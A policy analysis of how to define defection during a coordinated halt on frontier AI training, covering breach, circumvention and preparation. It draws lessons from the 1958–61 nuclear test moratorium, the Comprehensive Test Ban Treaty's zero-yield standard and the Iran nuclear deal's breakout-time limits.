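# Defining defection during a coordinated halt on frontier AI development

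## What a halt would stop, and three ways to exploit it

A coordinated halt on frontier AI development is an agreement among AI developers, or among states, to stop training AI models beyond a stated limit. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Supporters of a halt mostly want time for research on making these models safe, or for governments to decide whether anyone should build stronger ones. No binding halt was in force in early December 2026, but there were drafts, and individual companies had taken voluntary steps. For example, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had put off pre-training its next model until at least January.

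A party defects from a halt when it benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect some parties to see a strategic benefit in defecting, so they want agreements to rest on verification, by which they mean methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. But verification requires a rule to check against, and an AI company can do a lot of useful work without training a new model, such as buying chips, hiring, collecting data and improving its methods. Whether any of this is defection depends on what the parties agreed to stop.

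### What goes into a frontier model

Developers make a frontier model from compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the arithmetic that specialised chips perform during training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Algorithms are the methods that turn this arithmetic into a capable model, and algorithmic efficiency is the capability a method yields per unit of compute. Data is the text, code and worked problems from which the model learns. Few people can improve any of these at the frontier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts their number at thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, though AI systems are taking over a growing share of their work.

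If a halt limits only one input to AI development, improvements in the others can make up for it. Suppose a halt caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP, and researchers double algorithmic efficiency every year. After three years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, without breaking any rule. Finke (2026) accepts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute limit will not pause AI development, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving. Scher concludes that a durable halt has to address compute, data and algorithms.

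Most proposals start from compute because it is the easiest input to count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its Scientific Advisory Board, notes that inspectors can measure computing resources and that only a few companies have enough of them to develop frontier AI. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is what people fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, states a preference for limiting training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but settles for FLOP thresholds and adds limits on research.

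A halt might also restrict more than training. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish training from post-training (the later stages that refine a model) and inference (the running of a finished model). They argue that if dangerous models already exist, rules on training come too late and authorities have to look at inference. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) says a government could instead order companies to spend all their compute on inference, which would stop them from improving their models, including those they keep for internal use.

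### Halts, slowdowns and the parties to them

A slowdown lowers the rate of progress without stopping it, so cheating on a slowdown looks different from cheating on a halt. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a slowdown in which companies disclose what share of their compute goes to capabilities research. In its illustration, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Every participant continues the restricted activity, so a company cheats by doing too much of it and mislabeling the excess. Under a halt, each run is at least either allowed or prohibited.

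It also matters whether the parties are companies or states, because companies face a legal problem before they face a technical one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that US antitrust law condemns certain agreements between competitors without considering any justification, and that agreements to limit output are the standard example. A formal pact to stop developing models might fall into this category. A company that pauses alone makes no agreement and runs little risk, and a statute ordering every developer to stop would largely remove the problem. If companies make a pact without such a statute, the clauses that would make it work (notification, verification, and consequences for defection) would also prove in court that it existed. Companies therefore have a reason to leave their definition of defection unwritten, even though that makes it least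 useful.

States face no such bar, and treaty law gives them terms for describing violations, but no authority enforces compliance. Finke assumes that signatories could not switch off each other's chips, and that they would then comply mainly to avoid the damage a violation would do to their reputations. That damage depends on other governments agreeing that a violation took place.

### Breach, circumvention and preparation

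A developer that secretly trains a model with three times the compute allowed by the 10^25 FLOP cap commits a breach, which is conduct that a written rule of the agreement forbids. The parties may dispute the evidence that the training happened, but they are unlikely to dispute that such training would be a breach.

Another developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, adds layers to it, and trains the enlarged model with 9 × 10^24 more. It counts these as two runs, each below the cap, though training the finished model took nearly twice the permitted compute. This is circumvention, which means following the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) searched for loopholes in the compute thresholds of US and EU rules, and they list this kind of model expansion along with fine-tuning, the reuse of existing models and heavier use of inference.

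A developer can also exploit a halt by preparing, without starting a large training run. It could fill a data centre with chips and test its code on small models until it was able to pass the cap within weeks of deciding to. Preparation here means conduct that no rule forbids and that shortens the time a party would need to pass the cap once it decided to. This is called the breakout time, a measure from nuclear diplomacy.

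These labels depend on the text of the agreement. If the drafters add a rule against new data centres, building one changes from preparation to breach. Where the text doesn't address a case, states rely on the general law in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Its Article 31 requires them to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving the terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. This helps against circumvention, because a government would struggle to defend in good faith a reading of "training run" that makes any run lawful once it is split in two. It helps much less against preparation, because purpose only guides the interpretation of words already in the treaty, and no honest reading of "training run" covers buying a chip.

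In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on how far a state may go in preparing to breach a treaty. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. After Hungary stopped work in 1989, Czechoslovakia designed a substitute that it could run alone. It began building in November 1991, over Hungary's objections, and in October 1992 it closed the river and sent 80 to 90 percent of the water into its own canal. The Court held that only the diversion was wrongful. The construction was lawful because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned it and the work did not commit it to diverting the river. Hungary had declared the treaty at an end in May 1992, which the Court found premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet breached the treaty. A party that ends an agreement because another is preparing to breach it may therefore be acting unlawfully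 itself.

How well this applies to AI is debatable. Hungary could watch the dam being built for most of a year, and the last step happened in full view on an international river. A training run might also require long preparation, but its last step might take weeks and happen indoors. Parties worried about this would have to define the preparatory acts as breaches in the treaty, because general international law is unlikely to treat them that way.

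Treaty law also distinguishes material breaches from lesser ones. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or "the violation of a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose". Only a material breach entitles the other parties to suspend or end the treaty under that article. In a treaty with many members, they normally have to agree unanimously to do this, but any of them can suspend its own obligations if the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position. A halt treaty would very likely qualify. If its drafters called every reporting duty "essential", a member could suspend its obligations whenever another member violated one of those duties.

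### Baseline, test and judge

A company orders 100,000 chips before a halt and takes delivery six months into it. Whether this counts as defection depends on three choices, and the text of a halt agreement can easily leave all of them open.

One is the baseline for measuring the company's gain. The company has gained 100,000 chips compared with standing still, but nothing compared with what it would have done without a halt. The first baseline is easier to check, but under it a company that adds chips only to serve more customers would also count as defecting. The second is fairer but nearly impossible to audit, because it depends on plans that the company itself reports and has a strong incentive to inflate.

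The test for defection can look at intention or effect. The company may truthfully say that the chips are for customers, but they could train a model just as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how large the effect can be without any intention to defect. Two countries pause and comply fully, while their installed compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it cheated on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it cheated after two years of honest pause. The response window, the time between detecting a violation and the violator benefiting from it, therefore shrinks even though neither country has done anything the agreement forbids. The numbers come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism requires only that compute keeps growing.

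Dean and Larsen use an effect test for their slowdown, counting any compute with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also serves safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can hide large capability gains under another heading. That is reasonable for a percentage in a fortnightly report, where one misclassified project changes the total only slightly, but less so where that project would count as a treaty violation. Another test, suggested by the Danube judgment, is whether the party can still turn back. Chips pass this test easily because their owner can always leave them idle or sell them.

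Someone must also apply the test. Anthropic, in an essay that Felstead quotes, says a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Dean and Larsen assign this role to a third-party auditor, while Scher imagines a technical body with staff from certain signatory states. A court would have the most authority but would be the slowest option. The Danube ruling came almost five years after the river was dammed, whereas Gan puts the window for responding to a defection at months. In practice, the rival's government would be the first to judge a suspected defection, using its own intelligence and under pressure to act before it is sure.

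### Narrow and wide definitions

A narrow definition of defection forbids a few acts that outsiders can observe, mainly large training runs. Accusations under it are rare and mostly provable. But a developer that can't use its money and staff for training will use them for whatever the rule still allows, so the halt may redirect progress more than stop it.

The usual remedy is to widen the controls. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that begins with a compute threshold and then has to restrict research that would undermine the threshold, track chip production, and consolidate and monitor even small clusters capable of running catastrophically dangerous models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue more generally in *How to Catch a GPU* that anyone with the means to break the agreement must be subject to controls. They add that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may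 fall over time, so that more and more actors gain that capacity and enforcement eventually breaks down.

Well before that point, a wide definition covers people doing ordinary work. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading language models needed less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide, according to an analysis that Scher cites, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors would have to watch researchers instead. Suppose they screen 20,000 researchers, ten of whom are cheating, and the screening flags every cheat and one percent of the innocent. About 200 of the roughly 210 suspects would be innocent. Scher roughly estimates that the relevant population could reach tens of millions if it includes all software engineers and the employees of AI chip companies. Screening ten million people with the same error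 rate would produce about 100,000 false suspects for the same ten cheats. Governments that receive such lists will either learn to ignore them or act on some false accusations, and during a halt a false accusation can set off the race that the parties meant to prevent.

Where to draw the line between these two dangers depends partly on what the halt is for and how it is meant to end. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that sets out criteria for ending the treaty; they mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. A fixed end date is simple and easy to verify, but developers confident that the parties will not renew can use the remaining time to prepare. Finke notes that the restrictions might then need amending to cover preparation, which makes them harder to enforce. Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation works out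 the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a period Finke bases on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. A signatory that had already lawfully built its data centres could begin a forbidden run on the day the notice expires, while one that had held off building to respect the spirit of the halt would only then begin to build.

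Some plans set the restart date in advance. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan summarises, the United States and China pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. Each government would expect the other to be ready by then, so it would be odd to call that readiness defection, though they might well want to cap it. In Gan's example, however, cooperation is worth its monitoring costs for only 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, so readiness that is harmless in the last year of such a pause could wreck it in the second. If an agreement is meant to stop anyone from ever building superintelligence, there is no restart to prepare for, and the same stock of chips is hard to explain in any year.

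## Nuclear testing: the 1958–1961 moratorium and the 1996 test ban treaty

Nuclear powers have twice agreed to stop testing their weapons without defining a test in writing. From 1958 to 1961 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept an informal moratorium based on separate public promises. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is still not in force, although the major powers say they observe its ban. Both halts resemble a cap on AI training in that they stop a large, conspicuous step in making better weapons, while the laboratories keep their staff and continue most of their research.

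### Three promises that did not match

The Soviet Union had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s. At the end of March 1958 it announced that it was halting its tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend tests of "atomic and hydrogen weapons" for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and American testing stopped that day.

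The Soviet Union then tested twice more in November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, protested that it was testing during the negotiations. The condition in his offer had arguably failed within about a week, but he continued the suspension.

As the year ran out, the United States and Britain extended their promises to 31 December 1959. The Soviet Union declared, in Time magazine's paraphrase, that it would not resume testing until somebody else did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and was still testing there in April 1961. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* connects a test that month with the Algerian War. On Time's wording, the first French explosion freed the Soviet Union to test, though it waited another eighteen months. Because France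 was an American ally, Soviet planners also could not be sure that it kept its results from the United States.

The American promise had also changed by then. On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would lapse two days later (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce its intention before it did. Meanwhile, it would continue its "active program of weapon research, development and laboratory-type experimentation". From January 1960, the only remaining American commitment was to give notice, and Eisenhower set no minimum notice period. The government still had to distinguish tests from experiments, because it had to announce a test but could keep an experiment secret.

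### The Los Alamos experiments

It drew that line for a programme at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes the programme from the laboratory's side. In a fission bomb, chemical explosive compresses uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction begins. Older bombs were safe in an accident because crews kept the explosive and the nuclear material wholly or partly apart. Newer "boosted" designs, which add hydrogen isotopes to strengthen the fission, often made that impossible. Their designers instead aimed for one-point safety, meaning that an accident setting off the explosive at any single point would produce no nuclear yield.

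In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that a weapon's safety seemed to depend critically on where the detonation started. Their report cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems already in operation. The military halted some production and severely restricted how crews could handle the weapons. The laboratory wanted to redesign them, but that seemed impossible without nuclear tests.

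On 26 August Los Alamos proposed a way round the problem. Its staff would fire a weapon with too little fissile material for a chain reaction, then add slightly more in each later shot. Once their instruments detected a reaction that multiplied neutrons without sustaining itself, they could work out how the full weapon would behave in an accident. Thorn and Westervelt call such shots hydronuclear experiments. The laboratory was already studying a facility for them by early 1958, and a document from early 1959 in an archive kept by the advocacy group ICAAD describes a planned site in Nevada that could fire one shot a week, at a cost of about $4 million.

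The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, insisted that the President understand "the full implications of the experiments". The head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, promised Eisenhower that no shot would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. In a message dated 31 December 1959, the day the moratorium formally expired, Bradbury was told that the President had approved the experiments and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium's terms.

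The first shot took place on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed by 11 February. Up to April, the largest release of fission energy was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of high explosive. It reached a hundredth of a pound in a later safety series, and one experiment in June 1961 released four-tenths of a pound. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments in all, and the Livermore laboratory carried out a smaller number in Nevada.

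Thorn and Westervelt argue that these experiments were not nuclear tests. Since there is no official definition of a nuclear explosion, they propose that the fission energy should at least be comparable to that of the same mass of high explosive, about one kilocalorie per gram. No experiment in the series came close to that. They also argue that hydronuclear shots contribute almost nothing to the design of new boosted weapons, because boosting starts only after considerable fission has taken place. Herbert Scoville, a well-known opponent of testing, agreed that these were not bomb tests, reasoning that they had no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt accept his conclusion but point out that some of the yields were above zero.

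Their own account also supports the other side. Before the moratorium, work on the same safety question had counted as testing, and more than a third of the 29 Los Alamos tests of boosted designs between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests. The experiments also gave the United States the confidence, which it would otherwise have lacked, to refit one deployed weapon with a safer design. Less than a year into the moratorium, many of the laboratory's testing experts had moved to other work. The experiments rebuilt a team and restored part of the capability that the United States needed when it returned to underground testing. Their effect was therefore to make it quicker to resume testing, even if safety was the real reason for all of them.

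The government prepared a public announcement in case it needed one but never issued it. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until 1976, when Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, discussed it in a memoir. The secrecy proves little about motives, because weapons programmes are secret anyway. But it meant that the United States interpreted the moratorium by itself, without giving the Soviet government a chance to object.

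### Was the Soviet return to testing a defection?

On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the country was resuming tests. The first explosion came on 1 September. By the end of October the Soviet Union had set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. Designing devices, preparing a range and installing instruments takes longer than two days, so the preparations must have started well before the announcement. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode records that the US government learned of the announcement in advance through intelligence channels, but only in time to start drafting a reply.

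An American intelligence estimate of 7 September, which appears in the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), lists growing technical motives for testing, including missile defence, lighter warheads and more efficient use of fissile material. The analysts thought the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role in the timing. They were much less sure what the Soviet Union had done during the moratorium. In the CIA (1961) copy of the estimate, they wrote only that if there had been secret tests, some of the new tests would exploit the results.

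American officials had been preparing too. A day after Eisenhower's statement of December 1959, the Atomic Energy Commission (1959) drafted a reply to enquiries about how ready it was to resume testing and how it was improving that readiness. The State Department's *August 1961* lists a memorandum of 18 August on a possible announcement of resumed testing, and a letter on how to conduct "a meaningful series of tests", which the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote on the day of the Soviet broadcast. Despite these preparations, and although Eisenhower had announced the end of the moratorium twenty months earlier, Kennedy, in *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*, blamed the "termination of the moratorium" solely on a unilateral Soviet decision.

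The Soviet preparations neither breached nor circumvented the promises as worded. No promise mentioned preparation, both sides prepared, and the Soviet government could have called off its tests until the last moment. Even the resumption is hard to call a breach, because France had already tested. The better complaint is about surprise, since the Soviet Union was ready to run a large series at once while the United States had let much of its testing expertise disperse. But the Soviet government did announce its intention in advance, which is all Eisenhower had promised for the United States. A duty to give notice protects the other parties only if the notice period is long enough for them to catch up.

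A ban on preparation may not have worked better, because it would have required a rule for cases like the Los Alamos programme, where the same people made existing weapons safer and stayed in practice for testing new ones. The Soviet Union could have invoked such a ban against Los Alamos as easily as the United States could have invoked it against the Soviet test range.

### What "zero yield" forbids

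For the next three decades, governments mostly tied their test bans to what they could monitor. In February 1960, Eisenhower proposed ending tests only in environments "that can now be effectively controlled" (*The President's News Conference*, 1960). The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left out underground tests. A 1974 treaty capped these at 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Even that high a limit led to years of argument over whether the Soviets were cheating.

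When the Carter administration negotiated a full ban in the late 1970s, officials had to decide which experiments it would still permit. Thorn and Westervelt report that officials "labored interminably" over the question before settling on a limit of 100 pounds. The 1960 experiments informed much of this debate, though most participants did not know of them.

The same argument returned in the 1990s. According to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, the United States wanted to permit only a "whisper", while Russia and France sought limits thousands of times higher. In 1995 the Pentagon urged an even higher limit, against the wishes of the Energy Department and the US arms control agency. According to the disarmament institute Acronym, a wave of public protest against French tests in the Pacific put France on the defensive. On 10 August 1995 France dropped its demand for a threshold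 and endorsed a complete ban, and the next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

The treaty obliges its members "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (Scheinman, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*), but it does not define an explosion. The definition comes from the negotiators' shared understanding that the treaty prohibits any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction (US government fact sheets, cited in Rusten 2026, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*).

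"Supercritical" has an exact meaning. When an atomic nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the assembly is subcritical and the reaction dies out. With *k* = 0.9, for example, 100 fissions lead to 90 more, then 81, and so on, for a total of about 1,000. If *k* is above 1, the assembly is supercritical and the reaction grows. With *k* = 1.1, 100 fissions grow to about 1.4 million per generation after 100 generations, which take roughly a millionth of a second.

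Zero yield therefore means no self-sustaining reaction, so a permitted experiment can still release some nuclear energy. The United States carried out 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and Russia reportedly carried out some too. Under this reading, most of the 35 Los Alamos experiments would be lawful today. The few that became slightly supercritical would be violations, even though the White House had approved them as something other than tests.

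This rule has an advantage over a limit in pounds or tons because nobody can approach the limit and then argue about the last pound, and physicists with access to the experiment can say whether it broke the rule. Its legal weakness is that it is not in the treaty's text, so a government could privately adopt a looser reading without having to repudiate anything in public. Daryl Kimball's *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) says that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all share the understanding. Rusten still wants the United States, Russia and China to confirm that they follow a zero-yield standard and to discuss how each interprets its moratorium.

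### Why small tests escape detection

The CTBTO, the treaty organisation in Vienna, had certified 307 of its 337 planned monitoring facilities by February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). The facilities record seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive traces. The network detected all six North Korean tests, but it can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which is nearly three million times the largest energy release at Los Alamos.

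Weak signals are the main difficulty, because small earthquakes and mining blasts are common and resemble small tests. The smallest tests pose a more basic problem, because a seismometer measures how much the ground shakes, and that can't show whether *k* passed 1. In a hydronuclear experiment, almost all of the blast comes from the chemical explosive. The site planned for Nevada in 1959 was to handle blasts of up to 150 pounds, including any nuclear yield. Adding a thousandth of a pound of fission energy to such a blast would make no difference that a distant station could detect.

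A state can also weaken the seismic signal of a larger test by decoupling it, which means exploding the device inside a large underground chamber. According to NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, the device in an ordinary underground test sits in close contact with the rock, which carries the shock wave outwards. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) cites a 2012 National Academies study in which the best recorded result, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The study's estimate for hard rock was a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. The state cannot be sure beforehand how well the chamber will work, and a poor result could expose the test.

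Old test sites are harder places to cheat, because analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions there. Péczeli and Goodwin (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*, put the detectable size at such sites as low as a few tons. Detecting a signal is easier than proving its cause, however. The limits that governments have proposed can be set beside what monitors can see:

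| Energy in TNT equivalent | What it marks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 pounds | Largest release in the Los Alamos experiments | Thorn and Westervelt |
| 4–5 pounds | Most that the United States wanted to permit in the treaty talks | ADST |
| 100 pounds | Limit chosen by the Carter administration | Thorn and Westervelt |
| A few tons | Smallest explosion detectable at well-recorded test sites | Péczeli and Goodwin |
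| 10–200 tons | Limits sought by Russia and France | ADST |
| 500 tons | Limit urged by the Pentagon in 1995 | Acronym |
| About 500 tonnes | Smallest explosion the global network can identify | CTBTO |

The Pentagon's proposal, the loosest of these, is the only one that today's network could roughly enforce worldwide. It would also have permitted useful weapons work. According to the National Academies study, explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety tests and for developing simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons can help improve implosion designs. The negotiators chose to ban all of these explosions, accepting that they could not verify compliance from a distance at the lower yields. That choice was defensible if tests too small to detect remotely have little military value. The worrying range is between 100 and 500 tons, where a test has some military value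 and might escape detection if it is well placed and well muffled.

The treaty provides for short-notice inspections to investigate doubtful signals, but nobody can demand one until the treaty enters into force. That requires 44 named states to ratify it, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

### The accusations against Russia and China

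The United States has suspected Russia of secret tests for almost as long as the treaty has existed. In March 2001 the Congressional Research Service (2001) noted a press report of a "bitter division" among US intelligence agencies over whether Russia had secretly carried out very low-yield tests for several years. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said publicly that Russia was probably not observing zero yield. A State Department report covering 2020 went further, finding that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia denies the accusations, and Kimball notes that nobody has independently confirmed them. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm tests this small from outside.

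The accusation against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by decoupling. Liang describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said that China's "nuclear explosive tests" included "preparing for tests" with planned yields of hundreds of tons. That wording counts preparation as testing, but the treaty bans carrying out explosions, not preparing for them. If preparation counted, the United States and Russia would be open to the same accusation, since Rusten reports that all three countries maintain programmes for resuming tests.

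OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event and that there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The station was about 450 miles from Lop Nur, China's main test site.

The monitoring organisation replied the same day that it had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level, and that it could not determine their cause from these data. Rusten places the organisation's coordinates for the events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the old test site. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as can happen in an explosion,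 but NORSAR pointed out that earthquakes can look the same when a single good station supplies most of the data. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests. In an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited an earlier statement by the monitoring organisation that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. However, the network would often miss a test below 500 tonnes, so the statement does not rule one out. On the public evidence, an explosion is possible but a nuclear explosion is unproven. An inspection might have helped in the summer of 2020, but more than five years later it would be much less useful.

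In 1960, by contrast, the difficulty was that the parties had never settled what counted as a test. A Soviet scientist with every record from Los Alamos could have agreed with Bradbury on the yield of each shot and still have called them tests. An agreed definition might have ended that disagreement, but better instruments would not have. In the Chinese case, both governments can accept that a supercritical explosion is forbidden and still disagree about whether one happened, so more precise treaty language won't help. An AI halt would have the same problem if it clearly banned small-scale research but gave nobody a way to detect it.

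A rule of this second kind has a further weakness: a party can justify its own violation by pointing to one that nobody can prove or disprove. At the end of October 2025, before the details about China were public, President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon said this did not mean explosions. In February, however, SpaceWar carried remarks in which Yeaw said that an equal basis presumes a prior standard, and that one need "look no further than China or Russia" for it. Russia's president had meanwhile ordered options drawn up for a return to testing, and his spokesman said Russia would follow if the United States tested. Each government can describe its next step as a response, and a very low-yield test by any of them might leave the others as uncertain as they are now.

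### Measuring at the test site

Rusten recommends placing standard equipment close to each experiment to count the neutrons it emits, which would show whether the chain reaction sustained itself. Distant seismometers cannot detect this. The head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration publicly proposed a similar arrangement in June 2023, and US laboratories have studied how to install the equipment at their underground site in Nevada. The nuclear powers could do this voluntarily before the treaty enters into force, but they would have to let foreign equipment, and probably foreign experts, into some of their most secret facilities.

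There was some movement in that direction in autumn 2026. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of quiet talks between Washington and Beijing about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. By 6 October, the United States was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

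The United States was also trying to get better at detecting tests from outside. On 30 September NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to study the signals of decoupled explosions. Russia and others had questioned similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024, which shows that activity at a test site can look ambiguous to a rival even when its stated purpose is to detect cheating.

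Support for the treaty remains broad, with 188 signatures, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported 179 ratifications in September. Moscow blames the United States for the treaty not being in force, though Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, where the organisers had planted evidence of an imaginary test. Robert Floyd, who heads the monitoring organisation, told Kommersant in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that one group played the inspectors and another the inspected state. Real inspections cannot take place until the treaty receives the nine ratifications it still needs to enter into force.

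## The Iran nuclear deal: measuring violations by time to a bomb

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 dealt almost entirely with preparation, which the test bans had not restricted. Iran had no nuclear weapon and said it wanted none, but it was enriching uranium, and the machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. They wanted Iran's programme to stay peaceful, but that aim was too vague for inspectors to check, so the American negotiators expressed it as a time to a bomb, measured in months.

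### The one-year target

Breakout time meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. It was a matter of weeks when the talks began, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), and the American negotiators had instructions to raise it to a year and hold it there for at least a decade. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) describes the measure as an unclassified proxy for Iran's weapons capabilities. The measure combined several technical limits into one figure that politicians could compare. It also limited the time available to respond, because any delay in detecting a breakout would use up part of that year.

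Measuring the time to a bomb also required a figure for how much material is enough to make one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, already had such a figure, called the "significant quantity". It is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, or 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

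The significant quantity is a planning figure for inspections and includes an allowance for manufacturing losses. Moore (2025) warns in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* against reading it as the minimum needed for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, presents an analysis that would cut the figure to about an eighth of its current value. But inspectors use the figure to time their visits, and Moore points out that halving it for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections from the IAEA, which is chronically short of money.

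### What the deal limited

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. To enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, engineers turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it at high speed in centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so engineers connect many in a cascade. Power reactors typically use fuel with less than 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons use about 90 percent.

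Breakout time falls if Iran has a larger or more highly enriched stock of uranium, or more or better centrifuges. The technical part of the agreement, *Annex I* (published by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS), limits all of these. For 15 years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. For ten years, it could run only 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model. It could keep another 1,044 at a second site, Fordow, but could not enrich uranium there. The remaining machines went into monitored storage.

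Research on better centrifuges was harder to write a rule for, because a new model shortens breakout time only once someone has developed and built it. According to Common Dreams' *Iran Won Upfront Sanctions Relief* (2015), a US statement that April required research to be consistent with a breakout time of at least one year. This limited research by its effect on breakout time but did not specify which experiments were allowed.

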